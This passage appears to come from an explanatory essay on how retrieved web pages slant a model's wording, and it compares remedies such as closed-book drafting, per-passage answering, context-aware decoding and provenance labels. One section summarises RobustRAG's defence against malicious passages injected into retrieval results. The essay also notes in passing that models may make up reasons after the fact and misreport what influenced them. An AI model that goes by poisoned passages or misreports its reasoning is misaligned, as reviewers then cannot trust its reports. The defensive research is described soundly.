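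The model has to write the draft before the pages enter the prompt, because telling it to ignore them doesn't work well. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) tested six models by giving them passages and telling them to answer from their own knowledge. GPT-5.2 gave the answer it had learned 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with that answer, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% when the passage contradicted it plausibly. Making the instruction stronger or weaker changed the scores but not the pattern.

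*Deploying AI for Signal Processing education* (2025) describes a similar approach, research-then-revise, in which a model drafts a response, retrieves evidence and resolves inconsistencies. Its purpose is to reduce false statements. Using a draft and a record of changes to control framing is sensible, but a developer should run the four-condition comparison before relying on it.

The procedure roughly doubles the amount of writing, and the draft also influences the revision. If the draft opens with the fall in traffic, the revision will probably do so too, whatever the pages emphasize. The model may also search for pages that agree with its draft. The reasons it records may have been made up afterward, so a reviewer needs to compare them with the pages.

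A second model may be a poor choice of reviewer. Sun, Bai and Dredze had GPT-4o judge whether 50 answers matched a reference answer. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, GPT-4o's agreement with people averaged 0.79, compared with 0.90 between two people. In one case, the reference answer was that people can treat a toothache at home. GPT-4o marked a matching answer as incorrect because the answer repeated bad advice from the passage, such as polishing the tooth with sandpaper. A model reviewing the congestion record could similarly reject a change because the change conflicts with what the model learned in training.

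### Answering from each page separately

When a model reads five pages together, a slanted page can affect how it presents the facts from the other four. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, developed RobustRAG to prevent a few malicious passages from controlling an answer. In its basic form, the model processes each passage without seeing the others, and the software combines the results in one of two ways:

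- **Keywords.** The model answers once from each passage. The software counts how many answers contain each keyword and drops the rare ones. The model then writes a final answer from an alphabetical list of the rest, without the passages.
- **Next-token probabilities.** At each step, the software adds up the probabilities that the model assigns to each token when it reads each passage alone. If the leading token is ahead by more than a set margin, the software picks it. Otherwise, it picks the token that the model would write with no passages.

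Suppose "tax" has a probability of 0.90 with page A or B and 0.20 with page C, D or E, and "charge" has the remaining probability in each case. The totals are 2.4 for "tax" and 2.6 for "charge". With a margin of zero, the software writes "charge". With a margin of 1, which Xiang and colleagues used for some long answers, the lead of 0.2 is too small, so the software uses the closed-book word. So when the pages disagree about a term, this method can return to the learned framing.

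In tests with one malicious passage among ten, RobustRAG cut the success rate of attacks from over 90% in the worst cases to 15% or less. Its answers took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary ones. The increase was less than tenfold because each run processes only one passage. Quality fell more for long answers than for short ones. For biographies written by Mistral-7B, a quality score out of 100 fell from 78.4 to 64.8 with keywords and to 71.2 with the better of two probability settings.

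Xiang and colleagues designed RobustRAG to withstand a minority of malicious passages, and its guarantees no longer hold when half of the passages are malicious. If all five pages on congestion pricing shared a slant, combining five separate answers would preserve it. With the keyword method, even two pages might be enough, because the settings for long answers keep any keyword that appears in two of the five answers. The word "tax" could therefore reach the final list from pages A and B alone. The alphabetical list removes the order in which the pages present their facts, but the model then has to choose an order itself.

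Later work has tried to reduce computation or to keep more than one answer. *PRA-RAG* (2026) criticizes RobustRAG for having to generate several responses. Its method retrieves a wider set of passages and compares combinations of them as embeddings. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduced MADAM-RAG, which assigns one agent to each document. The agents answer separately, read an aggregator's summary of all the answers and may revise their own over several rounds. The aggregator also writes the final answer.

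MADAM-RAG is meant to drop false answers but keep multiple valid ones. For example, a question about Michael Jordan's year of birth has one answer for the basketball player and another for a professor with the same name. With GPT-4o-mini, MADAM-RAG scored 11.5 percentage points higher on ambiguous questions than a single prompt containing all the documents. But Wang and colleagues found that a large gap remained when some answers had more supporting documents than others, as happens in a slanted set of search results.

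These tests used factual questions, so they don't show that debate reduces the influence of source framing. An agent can challenge a wrong birth year by pointing to evidence, but no evidence shows that "charge" is more correct than "tax". Debate also takes a lot of compute when repeated for every answer. TRACE, the method in *Parameters vs. Context* (2026), uses debates only to create training data for a single model, which then answers without one.

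A user can give a chatbot each page in a separate conversation and ask the same question each time. If the answers from pages A and B open with the cost and the other three open with the fall in traffic, the user can see the disagreement that a combined answer might hide.

### Changing the probability of each word

Someone who runs an open model can adjust the influence of the pages directly. Context-aware decoding, which Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Trusting Your Evidence*, compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without the sources. It gives each token w the score

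$$s(w) = (1+a)\ln p_\theta(w \mid C, X, y_{<t}) - a\ln p_\theta(w \mid X, y_{<t})$$

Here a sets the strength of the adjustment, y_{<t} is the answer so far, and the other symbols mean the same as before. The software converts the scores back into probabilities that add up to 1.

Suppose the only possible words are "tax" and "charge". "Tax" has a probability of 0.80 with the sources and 0.30 without them, so "charge" has 0.20 and 0.70. With a = 0.5, the calculation for "tax" is

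$$\frac{0.80^{1.5}/0.30^{0.5}}{0.80^{1.5}/0.30^{0.5} + 0.20^{1.5}/0.70^{0.5}} = \frac{1.306}{1.306 + 0.107} \approx 0.92$$

Other values of a give these results:

| a | Probability of "tax" |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0.30 (the closed-book probability) |
| −0.5 | 0.57 |
| 0 | 0.80 (no adjustment) |
| 0.5 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.97 |

A positive value increases the difference that the sources make, and a value between −1 and 0 reduces it. At −0.5, "tax" is still the more probable word, so software that always picks the most probable token would still write it. It would stop writing "tax" only below about −0.62.

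Shi and colleagues developed a method to make models follow their sources more closely. In one of their examples, a model answers that Argentina has won two World Cups even though the document in its prompt lists three. They set a, which controls the strength of the method, to 0.5 for summaries and 1 for text that contradicted what a model had learned. On questions whose documents contained a substituted answer, the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA gave that answer 37.7% of the time with the method and 9.6% without it.

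Most published work in this area also aims to increase a model's reliance on the context, and research continues (e.g. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, 2026). Greater reliance helps when a document corrects an outdated fact. But it would also make a model more likely to copy "driver tax" from page A, so a method that reduces factual errors can strengthen the influence of source framing.

In another paper, *Parameters vs. Context*, Bi and colleagues (2025) developed CK-PLUG, a method that can increase or decrease a model's reliance on the context. It measures the entropy of the next-token probabilities with and without the context. If the context raises the entropy, CK-PLUG treats this as a sign of conflict and replaces the probabilities with a weighted mixture. A setting of 1 uses the closed-book probabilities, and a setting of 0 uses only the change that the context caused.

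The researchers tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on passages that contained false answers. Among Llama-3-8B's responses that matched either the learned answer or the false one, the share that matched the learned answer ranged from 9.9% to 71.9%, depending on the setting. Without the method, it was 43.5%. (The abstract gives 42.1%, which is the result at the middle setting.)

The check for conflict matters for quality. When Bi and colleagues removed it and used the setting that most favored the context, the share of Llama-2-7B's responses that contained either answer fell from 74.8% to 30.7%. But the check could miss framing. In the example above, the entropy falls from 0.88 bits without the sources to 0.72 bits with them. Because the model has become more certain, CK-PLUG would find no conflict and leave "tax" at 0.80. Bi and colleagues tested factual answers, but with framing,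 a slanted page may often make a model more confident in its choice of words.

Both methods require extra computation because they calculate two sets of probabilities for every token, and neither works on a chatbot that doesn't provide these probabilities. They also act on one token at a time, so they can't directly restore a fact that the answer leaves out.

### Showing readers where statements came from

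An assistant can also leave the answer as it is and label each statement as sourced, learned or both. Models often fail to report what influenced them, so software should assign the labels by checking the retrieved pages and a set of closed-book answers:

| Supported by a retrieved page | Appears in closed-book answers | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Sourced |
| No | Yes | Learned |
| Yes | Yes | Both |
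| No | No | Origin unknown |

The 12 per cent fall in traffic would be labelled "sourced". The word "tax" should be labelled separately from the rest of its sentence, and its label would be "both" if it appears on pages A and B and in some of the closed-book answers.

These labels show where a statement was available, not what caused the model to write it. In the earlier example of elaboration, the point about commuters would be labeled "learned", which would hide page A's influence. Readers might also take "both" to mean that two independent sources agree, even though the model may have learned the claim from an older copy of the same page.

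Generating the closed-book answers also takes extra compute. None of the experiments described so far tested whether readers understand such labels, so a developer should test them before assuming they help. One group could read the congestion answer with labels and another without, and both could then say where the word "tax" came from and what they think of the policy.

An easier option is to attribute contested terms to the people who use them. Instead of calling congestion pricing "in effect a tax on drivers", the answer could refer to "a $10 daily fee, which opponents call a driver tax". The assistant has to check that opponents do use the term, since the attribution is itself a factual claim. It should state established facts, such as the fall in traffic, without attribution. Attributing terms doesn't change the order of points or restore omitted ones, so the answer could still put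 every drawback before the first benefit.

### The model's own slant and newer facts

Reducing the influence of search results can restore the model's own slant and discard newer facts, which is a serious problem for methods that simply weaken the sources. Suppose page C reports the 12 per cent fall in traffic, and the model is choosing between "12" and "20". The probability of "12" is 0.95 with the pages and 0.10 without them. Context-aware decoding with a = −0.5 would lower it to 0.59, so the setting that makes "tax" less likely would also produce many wrong figures.

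The framing a model learned in training may also be slanted, as the experiment on historical summaries suggested, so reducing the influence of balanced pages could make an answer more one-sided.

*Task Matters* gives another reason to avoid a single setting for every answer. When Sun, Bai and Dredze added explanations to passages that contradicted what models had learned, the models relied on those passages more. The models' scores rose when they were asked to answer from the passage and fell when they were asked to answer from learned knowledge. Repeating the passage also helped with the first task, but the paper is inconsistent about whether it harmed the second. An answer about congestion pricing involves both tasks, because the model should take this year's traffic figure from the pages but has no similar reason to copy their loaded terms.

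The objection is much weaker against remedies that add evidence. Searching for both sides and choosing pages by stance keep the newer facts, and can correct a slant the model learned in training as well as one in a retrieved page. A closed-book draft can also take in new facts, as long as the model revises it properly. Developers should therefore start by supplying the missing side, and reduce the sources' influence only where the dispute is about wording.

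They can test for both problems at once. Suppose two sets of pages both report the 12 per cent fall, but one presents the fee as a cost to drivers and the other as a benefit to the city. These invented counts, each out of 40 answers, compare two remedies:

| Remedy | Cost frame with cost-framed pages | Cost frame with benefit-framed pages | Correct figure with cost-framed pages |
|---|---|---|---|
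| None | 28 | 4 | 37 |
| Two-sided search | 17 | 12 | 36 |
| Strongly weakened sources | 9 | 8 | 15 |

Weakening the sources brings the two framing counts closest together, but most of the answers no longer include the correct figure. The two-sided search leaves a slightly larger gap but keeps nearly all the correct figures, so it is the better remedy in this example.
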